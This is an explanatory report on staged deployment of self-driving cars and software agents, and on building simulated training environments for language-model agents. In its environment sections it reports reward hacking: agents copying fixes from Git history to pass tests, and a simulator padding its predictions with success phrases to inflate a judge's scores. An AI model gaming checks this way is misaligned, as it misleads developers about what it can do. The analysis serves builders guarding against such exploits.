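Developers often combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's version. Its central claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some crashes. Victor's (2021) slides on Waymo's method divide the argument into a goal, the reasoning that supports it, and the evidence for each part of that reasoning.

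Before Waymo releases a new software version to its whole fleet, staff from different parts of the company compare the version's results with targets set in advance for each test method. They make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for these decisions. Setting targets in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but Waymo itself chooses the targets, runs the tests and approves the release.

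The crash record provides a check on those decisions after release. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. But the comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways. An average over all driving can also be excellent even if the cars handle one unusual situation badly.

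International rules now follow a similar approach. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal required manufacturers to run virtual, track and real-world tests, prepare a safety case, have a system for managing safety within the company, and carry out monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

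Manufacturers can use each of the three kinds of test to check the others. For example, a manufacturer could simulate 10,000 versions of a car cutting in, repeat 20 of them on a track to check the simulator, and then drive in traffic to find out whether real drivers cut in ways that the simulator left out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That makes it harder to design a car merely to pass a known test, but leaves more to the judgement of the people assessing the evidence.

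The forum adopted two sets of rules. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. In *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), ERTICO expected it to enter into force in late July. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to write into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expected Canada to update its standards "in the coming years". So adoption in June did not put the same rules in force everywhere by December. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

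### The closed lanes that testing missed

Waymo's freeway testing did not prevent its cars from driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes six times in April 2026 when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

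The software had failed to recognize the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo did not explain in the filing why earlier testing had missed the problem. The software may have handled construction zones and other hazards well separately but not together.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help cars that entered one. It began updating the cars on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

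The changes were not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so a crash count would have included none of the eleven. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that one car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

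On November 11, California restricted Waymo's permit, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city and continued testing with trained specialists at the wheel, the stage before driverless operation. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a lasting remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

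The June update may have fixed the specific failures of April and May, but the later incidents show that it did not make the cars reliable around closed lanes in general. Specialists at the wheel can now prevent more of these mistakes, but testing will reveal the remaining ones only if the cars encounter enough different closures.

### The same steps for software agents

A software agent (here, a language model connected to tools such as a database or an email account) can also take on real work gradually. An example would be an agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

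In a dry run, the agent works through real requests, but the software around it records refunds instead of issuing them. Like shadow mode, this doesn't show how the agent would respond to the real results of its actions. If the agent "pays" a customer $40 and then checks the account, it finds no payment and may try again, but only because the dry run blocked the first refund. The customer also never gets a refund to complain about, so the shop doesn't learn how the agent would have handled a reply saying the amount was wrong. Replaying past conversations with a new model has the same limitation.

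With read-only access, the agent can look at live records but not change them. The shop should enforce this through the permissions on the agent's account, because a written instruction not to change anything depends on the agent obeying it. Read-only access still carries some risk, because an agent that can read customer records and open web pages could leak a customer's address by including it in a web request.

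Next, the agent can act, but a person must approve anything consequential, such as a refund above $100 or the deletion of an account. The approver has more time to decide than a safety driver in a car at freeway speed, because a refund can usually wait. Approvers can still lose focus, however. Reviewing 300 requests a day at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and someone who has approved the first 290 may barely read the rest. The approver should see the exact action, not only the agent's summary. The shop also needs a limit on total refunds, because the agent could otherwise issue three $90 refunds without review.

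Finally, the shop can let the agent work alone for a small share of customers, compare the results with those of the old system, and expand in steps. If something goes wrong, the shop can roll back to the previous version, but customers will already have read the emails and may have spent the money. Irreversible actions should therefore need approval for longer than other actions.

A small release can still miss rare failures. If a company's agents fail badly on one task in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 tasks will probably show no such failure, but after a full release, agents handling a million tasks a day would fail badly about 20 times a day.

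### One update, many copies

Human drivers have different habits and make different mistakes, but copies of one program can all make the same mistake in the same situation, as the seven cars that drove between the cones on May 18 did. A software update can also introduce a mistake into every copy.

A software update can make a car unsafe by interacting with an older feature, even if neither is dangerous alone. This has already happened to Waymo. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

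Waymo deployed that version broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo rolled out a fix in steps to the 3,067 vehicles that needed it. Most of the incidents the regulator was reviewing had happened after November 2025, so it later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

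The number of cars limits how far such an error can spread. A company that hosts a language model has no comparable limit and can switch millions of users to a new version within minutes. It can withdraw the version just as quickly, but agents using it may have sent millions of messages by then. Stopping is also less reliably safe for an agent than for a car, which can often pull over. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

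The shop may not control when its agent changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the evidence from the dry runs and the limited release applies to an agent the shop no longer uses. The shop can ask the supplier to keep the old version available while it repeats the stages with the new one.

Releasing the new version gradually helps only if the situations that matter come up while it has few users. Suppose the shop uses it for 1 percent of customers from the 10th of the month and for everyone from the 20th. If the agent mishandles the month-end accounts, the trial won't reveal the problem, and every copy will make the mistake on the 31st.

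## How are software environments built for training language-model agents?

Before an agent handles refunds for a real shop, its developers can let it practise in a simulated one. These synthetic environments combine a copy of the software with tools, tasks and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the agent's attempts. By 2026, building them was a large industry, and researchers had generated a thousand simple ones automatically for less than a dollar each. Builders worry most about graders that give full scores for work the agent hasn't done, because training then teaches the agent to cheat.

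### The parts of an environment

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a Markov decision process in which the agent observes only part of the state. The mathematics is the same as for a robot, but the actions are mostly text. The model writes a command or a request to a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text or a web page. The model then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far.

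In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Two of the tasks they describe show what the builder of an environment has to supply.

| Part | Fixing a bug | Finding a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A code repository with a bug and a failing test | A copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices |
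| Tools | Commands for reading, changing and running code | Clicking and typing on the page |
| Task prompt | Fix the bug so that the tests pass | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates |
| Grader | Runs the tests | Checks the agent's answer |

Finding the cheapest flat on a simulated listings site is an easy task to grade because the builder controls the listings and can work out the answer in advance. On the real site, the right answer could change while the agent was searching.

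Builders often deliver an environment as a container, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run. Developers can start many identical copies of the container and discard them afterwards. A cloned spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment usually has only one task.

### One bug, sixteen attempts

Suppose an online shop's program applies a discount code twice whenever a customer changes the number of items in the basket. The agent receives a description of the bug and a copy of the code. It searches for the files that handle discounts, runs the tests to see the failure, changes a few lines and runs the tests again. When it stops, the grader runs the full set of tests. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass, including those that passed before, and 0 otherwise.

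The training program gives the same task to, say, 16 copies of the agent, each with a fresh copy of the code. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, which is how it explores. A common method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

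If 4 of the 16 attempts fix the bug, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. When the whole attempt gets a single score, that score applies to every action in it, so a pointless search in a successful attempt also becomes a little more likely. This effect tends to average out over many tasks, because pointless searches occur in failed attempts too.

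If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean and every $A_i$ is zero. The agent then learns nothing from the task, although the developers had to run all 16 attempts.

An agent often fails every attempt at a very hard task, even when success is possible. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time, 16 attempts have a 72 percent chance of containing no success. With 64 attempts the chance falls to 27 percent, and with 128 to 8 percent. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, so builders may ask a person to try it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would save some currently unsolvable tasks for later in training. Another suggestion was to drop a task once the agent succeeds about 70 percent of the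 time.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Builders often create coding tasks from a project's history. They find a bug that programmers have fixed and restore the code to its state just before the fix. But Git, the version-control program most projects use, stores every saved change, so if the builder copies the whole history, the fix is still in the container.

An agent working on the discount bug could list the saved changes, find one called "Stop applying discount twice" and copy it into the current code. All the tests would pass, and the attempt would score 1. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that models do cheat this way, by "checking out future commits", or by searching for a published solution.

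Suppose the agent tries honestly to find the bug in 15 attempts and fails, and in one more attempt it copies the fix from the history. The copied fix gets +3.87, the same as an honest success would have got, and each honest attempt gets −0.26. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to look through the history and less likely to investigate the bug. If the builder used the same script to prepare thousands of tasks, the trick works on all of them. The success rate rises quickly, and the developers may take this for progress, but the agent will have no fix to copy when it later meets a new bug in a real shop's code.

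Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited errors in simulated physics, and their strange swimming revealed it. A software agent can similarly cheat by copying the fix that real programmers wrote. This is harder to notice because the finished code looks excellent, so someone has to examine the commands the agent ran. Builders can delete the project's later history, which contains the fix, and block web searches, but agents may find other shortcuts. One founder said that checking a grader takes "many many iterations".

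This explains why interviewees most consistently named resistance to such exploits as the mark of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to them over the previous year. An agent trained on an exploitable task learns something its developers don't want it to, whereas an impossible task wastes computing time.

As a precaution, builders can check how the agent reached its result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn real jobs* that the startup Plato does this in its copies of office work and also checks whether the agent followed the rules. These checks could catch the agent reading the project's later history if the builder thought to forbid it or the grader recognizes it as cheating.

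### From benchmarks to training grounds

Researchers first built many of these environments to test agents. SWE-bench (2023) tested whether models could resolve real problems reported by users of open-source software. WebArena (2023) gave agents working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and OSWorld (2024) gave them desktop computers running inside virtual machines. A few hundred well-made tasks can be enough for a test, but training needs many more. Training also needs more robust graders, because it rewards an agent for every mistake the grader makes in the agent's favour.

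Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that even the test graders for WebArena and SWE-bench made wrong judgements, and that both benchmarks needed revision to correct them.

Developers have automated much of the work of building coding environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project turned 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub into 21,336 tasks. The project kept only changes that programmers had accepted and that came with a clear description and tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project's software. Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after each change was applied. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the change broke no other tests.

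Another project, SWE-smith, avoids the shortage of suitable changes by adding bugs to working code. A language model might insert a subtle error, or a program might remove a loop. The pipeline keeps the bug if at least one test then fails. Kourabi and Patel expect leading labs to combine both methods. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

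### What environments cost

The first training environments mostly covered mathematics and coding, where answers are easiest to check. By early 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed saw office work, including expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, as a major area of growth. They also expected longer tasks that involve several programs.

Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that a copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Single tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. The environment company Mechanize estimated that labs spent about $2,400 on computing for each task in training, so a bad $200 task could waste twelve times its price in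 computing.

Good environments were harder to buy than large numbers of them. One lab researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let an AI write the site and barely check it. Founders said they could find experts to write tasks but struggled to manage them and check their work. Some experts might, for example, be letting a language model write the tasks.

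Spending has grown since then. Xu Chao's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reports a July 2026 discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts estimated that leading labs would together spend well over $10 billion on environment data that year. They also estimated that these labs would pay more than $10,000 for one of the best coding tasks. SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence* puts the annualized revenue of Mercor, Surge and Handshake at $1 billion or more each, though these companies also sell other training data. Newer companies such as Fleet and Mechanize were at around $100 million.

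Computing still costs far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Some of the new money pays for records of how companies work. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on this data, including internal procedures, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. It argues that real work involves missing information and exceptions that need judgement, which someone building an environment might not think to invent.

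### A thousand environments written by a language model

Wang and colleagues tried to make environments much more cheaply with Agent World Model, a pipeline in which the language model GPT-5 writes each environment as an ordinary program. The program's code then determines what each action does, which makes the environment more consistent than one in which a language model generates the software's responses as the agent acts.

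The pipeline starts with the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 uses them as examples to propose other services. Filters then remove near-duplicates and services where people mainly read, such as news sites. The final 1,000 include versions of real services, such as Spotify, and invented ones, such as a management system for veterinary practices.

GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each service, and these determine what the software must do. If a task is to cancel an order, for instance, the database needs a table of orders with a column for their status. GPT-5 designs the database and fills it with sample records that make every task possible. It then lists the tools an agent will need before writing the code for them, because writing the code directly often produced inconsistent tools. The average environment has 18.5 database tables, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

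After generating the database, sample records or code, the pipeline tries to run them. If something fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. To save money, the researchers accepted databases in which up to 10 percent of the tables or records failed. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments, far less than the $20,000 for a website copy. However, agents can only call tools in these environments, which have no pages to view or click.

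Many of the environments also have bugs. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of them, found at least one bug in 74, and judged that bugs made 14 percent of the tasks impossible. The researchers inspected the bugs by hand and traced 44 percent to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle and 14 percent to operations that broke the database's rules. About 4 percent of training attempts ran into an error in the environment.

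### How the pipeline checks the work

GPT-5 also writes a checking program for each task, which compares the database before and after the attempt. A GPT-5 judge then makes the final decision, using the program's findings and a full record of the attempt. A completed task scores 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and a failure 0. If the agent breaks the rules for calling tools, for example by naming a tool that doesn't exist, the attempt ends at once with a score of −1.

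Wang and colleagues give examples of why they use both checks. In one attempt, an error led the agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the duplicate. Its later actions all appeared to work, so a judge reading only the record could have passed the attempt, but the original event in the database had not changed. In another attempt, the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. The checking program alone would have marked this as a failure, but the judge concluded from the record that the agent had succeeded.

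Combining the two checks also produced better agents. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on a test of tool use after training with both, compared with 60.0 with the program alone and 55.5 with the judge alone.

However, a judge that can overrule the database might also be fooled by a convincing record. The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge 100 attempts five times each, and its five verdicts on whether the task was complete agreed for 91 of them. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not whether its verdicts are correct or how it would fare against an agent that had learned to exploit it.

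### Results outside the training set

The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 526 of the environments, the most their computing budget allowed. Each training step used 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so 1,024 separate copies of the environments ran at once. They then tested the models on three benchmarks they had not used to build the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right tools correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data.

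| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 billion | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 billion | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8 billion | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14 billion | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.4 | 12.3 |

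All nine scores improved, which is good evidence that skills from invented software carry over to other software. The evidence is weakest for real services, which MCP-Universe tests. Its percentages imply that it has 179 tasks, so the smallest model solved one more task after training, and the other two solved eight and seven more.

The gains also came mainly from easier tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the simplest tasks but by only 1.1 on the hardest. Performance depended heavily on the variety of training environments. Training the smallest model on only 10 environments made it much worse, while 100 brought large gains and 526 brought more. Each model never solved about a quarter of the training tasks, so it could learn little from them beyond how to earn partial credit and avoid invalid calls.

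Training on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 environments, produced better results on τ²-bench but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3 from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with those in τ²-bench. If so, a high score on one benchmark may only show that the training tasks resembled the test tasks.

### Why developers simulate software

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues recommended simulation so that agents could make dangerous mistakes without doing harm. That motive remains. Li and colleagues list safety risks and privacy among the reasons to avoid training on real systems, and Stanciuc reports that agents can practise in Plato's fake offices without touching real money or records. This protection depends on the simulation having no working connection to real systems.

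But developers would need simulated software even if mistakes on real systems were harmless. Training one of Wang and colleagues' models could take up to about 98,000 attempts (96 steps of 1,024 attempts each). Real services are usually too slow and expensive for training on this scale, and many companies offer no way for a program to use theirs. Some companies also keep agents out. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

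Repeatability may matter even more, because the scoring method compares 16 attempts, and the comparison is fair only if they all start from the same state. On a real booking site, the first agent to book the cheapest flat would make the task impossible for the other 15. Wang and colleagues give each attempt its own copy of the database and restore the original afterwards.

Builders can make practice cheap and repeatable by leaving out anything the tasks don't require, but to teach an agent about danger, they have to include things it could damage and rules it could break, and penalize it when it does either. Plato's checks on whether an agent followed the rules are a step toward this.

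Agent World Model's tasks begin after the user has logged in, so agents get no direct training in respecting access limits. It also contains no deliberately corrupted data or malicious instructions. Its scoring encourages agents to use tools and penalizes them for refusing. Wang and colleagues think this may explain why the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They warn that an overeager agent could open data without permission or make irreversible changes, and they want developers to train agents on access limits and test them against attacks before deployment.

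## Can a language model simulate the software an agent will use?

A language model can simulate software well enough for agents trained on its replies to improve on tasks outside the simulation. But it can return results that real software never would, and it is least reliable when an action fails or changes many things at once. The main training experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they learned to avoid doing harm.

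### Writing the reply instead of running the code

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes a program once, and that program then responds to every agent. A language model can instead take the program's place, reading each of the agent's actions and writing what the software would have returned.

Suppose an agent handling refunds asks for the details of order 1182. There is no order database. The simulating model has a description of the tools, the starting conditions and a record of everything so far, and it writes a reply such as "one kettle, $40, delivered 3 May". In symbols, it computes

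$$\hat o_{t+1} = f(c, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t, a_t),$$

where *c* is the description, each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the agent saw before it. The formula has no separate record of the software's state, so the model has to work out the state from the text every time.

A language model's simulation can become inconsistent over a long task. For example, an agent might delete a file called old_prices.csv from a server at step 3. When the agent lists the folder at step 40, the model might include the file again because its name appeared in several earlier listings. The agent may conclude that the deletion failed. If this happens often in training, the agent may also learn that deleting a file has no lasting effect.

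| | Running code | Language model as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The program stores every change | Later replies can contradict earlier ones |
| Coverage | Only software that someone has built or copied | Anything the model can simulate from a description |
| Cost | Expensive to build well, cheap to run | Quick to set up, but every action needs a model's reply |
| Invented results | Limited to bugs and made-up sample data | Possible in any reply |

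*AutoForge* (2025) warns that a simulating model can give different feedback for the same action, and *ToolVerse* (2026) adds that such models track lasting changes poorly. Developers accept these faults mainly because language models can simulate a wide range of tools. *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant way to address the cost of maintaining real tools for training, and cites a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that simulates more than 20,000 tools. Simulation can still take a lot of computation. If agents attempt 4,000 tasks 16 times each and take 50 actions per attempt, the simulator has to write 3.2 million replies.

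### Right replies, wrong records

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 400 single actions. They gave each model the software's complete stored data, the tool's code and the agent's request. The model had to predict the reply and every change to the data, and the researchers checked its predictions by running the code.

The models predicted the data correctly at least 99 percent of the time when nothing should have changed, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when something should have. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72 percent with one change, and no model exceeded 4 percent with five. Even when they got the data wrong in cases with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64 percent of the time. An agent could therefore receive a perfect confirmation of a refund that never appears in the simulated account.

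These figures probably understate how well the models would do in practice. The models answered without reasoning first, and a prediction was counted as wrong if it had a single wrong value, even a clock time the model couldn't have known. However, the models received the correct data before each action, whereas a simulator in a long task has to reconstruct it from the conversation.

Training a language model on recorded interactions makes it much better at simulating simple environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of recorded attempts at text-based tasks. In a simulated household, its predictions exactly matched the environment's next reply 99.9 percent of the time. The best general-purpose model, given three examples, reached 77 percent.

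The researchers then let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained simulator and replayed the same actions in the original program. In household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96 percent as often as agents working directly in the program. The figures were 91 percent for science experiments and 92 percent for text adventures, but only 67 percent for a web shop, where search results are much harder to predict.

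### Training a model to be the software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically as simulators. They simulate terminals, coding tools, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and connected services such as databases. For phones, browsers and desktops, the models write a text description of what the screen would show.

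The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions with real software and trained the models in three stages. First, the models learned to predict the software's replies and were also trained on texts about subjects such as law and medicine, since simulating a hospital's records system takes some medical knowledge. Next, they learned from 7,094 worked examples to reason about what an action would do before writing the reply. Finally, in reinforcement learning, another language model scored their predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. A tenth of the reward came from programs that could check some answers exactly.

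In this last stage, the simulator learned to inflate the judge's scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. An agent practising with such a simulator could be told that its failed actions had succeeded. Zuo and colleagues countered this with the exact checks and stricter instructions for the judge.

They then compared the models' predictions with 2,170 replies from real software. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and four points above the model it was built from. It did worst on web search (37.8), where a correct reply depends on what is on the web at the time.

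A simulator may be better judged by its effect on the agent's decisions than by how closely its replies match the real ones. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a simulator should lead the agent to the same decision it would make in the real environment. By that standard, omitting an error message matters more than getting a timestamp wrong, which usually wouldn't change the agent's decision.

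The smaller Qwen simulator is known to miss errors. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 700 terminal scripts chosen to be difficult, so the overall figures don't describe ordinary use. It predicted the exit code, which signals success or failure, correctly for 91 percent of the scripts and the exact output for 48 percent. It clearly leaned towards predicting success. It got the exit code right for 97 percent of the scripts that ended normally, but for only 4 of the 13 that ended in an error and about half of the 75 that ran out of time or memory.

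Imgrund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a script that cleans up a project folder. The script reads the folder's location from a setting. The simulation treats that setting as present, but it is missing on the real machine, so the script deletes system programs instead.

### Four thousand environments from a few recordings

Zuo and colleagues used the larger simulator to train agents for OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which agents handle email, schedules, files and code. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw. They reduced each recording in a small pool of real ones to a user's request and a starting state, which listed details such as installed programs, files and account settings.

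They then varied both parts. For example, if an agent in a recording read an email and moved a dentist's appointment, a new version might have a full calendar, a reworded request, or an added instruction to notify a colleague. They produced 4,000 environments this way. For each task, they also generated a checklist of what should be true at the end and used it to determine the reward.

The agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, could take up to 50 turns per attempt. The team trained one copy with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator and another with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not specially trained as a simulator. They then tested both copies on two benchmarks for this kind of agent.

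| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Qwen3.6-Plus as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The quality of the simulator evidently matters, since the general model, Qwen3.6-Plus, brought almost no improvement. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the three training stages, because Qwen-AgentWorld wasn't built from Qwen3.6-Plus. The model it was built from had scored 54.7 on the test of simulated replies, against 50.8 for Qwen3.6-Plus, so it would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment also didn't include an agent trained on real OpenClaw software.

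### When a less realistic simulator teaches more

Plain simulation did little for tasks that use connected services. After training with it, a similar agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on another, MCPMark. Zuo and colleagues then gave the simulator instructions for each task that specified the end state that counted as success and told it to create difficulties, such as returning occasional errors or completing only part of a batch. Training with this version raised the scores to 36.1 and 33.8. The instructions both gave the simulator more information and made it harder to work with, so the result doesn't show which change helped more.

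For web search, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it won't mistake the invented facts for real ones. The simulator also kept complete answers out of its search summaries. On a benchmark of real web searches, an agent trained in the simulator scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for one trained on a live search engine.

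The agent trained in invented worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained on the live search engine dropped to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. Opening more pages was useful here, but an agent can just as easily pick up a bad habit from a simulator's peculiarities.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, that training an agent in simulation could work better than training it on the original software. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate office programs. The agent trained this way completed 64.7 percent of tasks involving two programs and 34.5 percent of those involving three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 percent after training with the benchmark's own software. More informative error messages may be one reason. In one example, the original software returned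 a fixed failure message, while o4-mini's message gave the cause, a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break. Such messages can speed up learning, but the agent won't get them when it later uses the real software.

### How real tools differ from practice tools

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues apply the division into observations, actions, transitions and rewards to software agents. Their main example concerns observations. Agents train mostly on requests in English, but users write in many languages. A model may understand a Chinese request and pick the right tool, but fill in a value in Chinese where the software accepts only English. The paper's error rates for this problem come from an earlier study of multilingual tool use.

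| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

All three models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less text is available in Igbo, so poor command of the language doesn't fully explain the errors. If a language model simulates the software, it might hide these errors completely. When the agent searches for shirts in "红色" instead of "red", the simulating model can understand the word and return red shirts, while a real database may find nothing.

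Actions differ between training and real use because the tools in training are usually distinct from one another, whereas a company may have several with similar names or overlapping functions. Transitions differ because real services time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data. Rewards in training usually depend only on whether the agent got the right answer, so it may choose a slow or expensive tool when a faster or cheaper one would do.

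### Which remedies have been tried?

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose borrowing remedies from robotics but don't test them, since their paper is a research agenda. Their proposals include learning a correction that turns simulated tool results into realistic ones, and screening each action before it takes effect. They cite a system that already intercepts unsafe tool calls, but they only propose adapting it to flaws in a simulator.

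*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested domain randomization. The study first measured how 22 kinds of disturbance affected 21 models on short tasks. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, though the study didn't test changes of language. Confusing duplicates of tools typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, temporary errors by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40.

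They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with all of these disturbances except the temporary errors. Misleading information lowered this model's accuracy by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 for a model trained on clean examples. Temporary errors lowered it by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5, even though the training examples had included none. Randomization therefore removed only a little over a quarter of the loss from each of these disturbances, and it did not reduce the loss from duplicate tools.

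Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement on temporary errors to the trained model giving up less often. Their benchmark gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool and none for stopping to report the failure, even when the error was a refusal of access. Retrying makes sense when a search times out, but a refund that timed out may already have gone through, so retrying could pay the customer twice. An agent that has been refused access should often ask a person before retrying.

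### Does caution carry over too?

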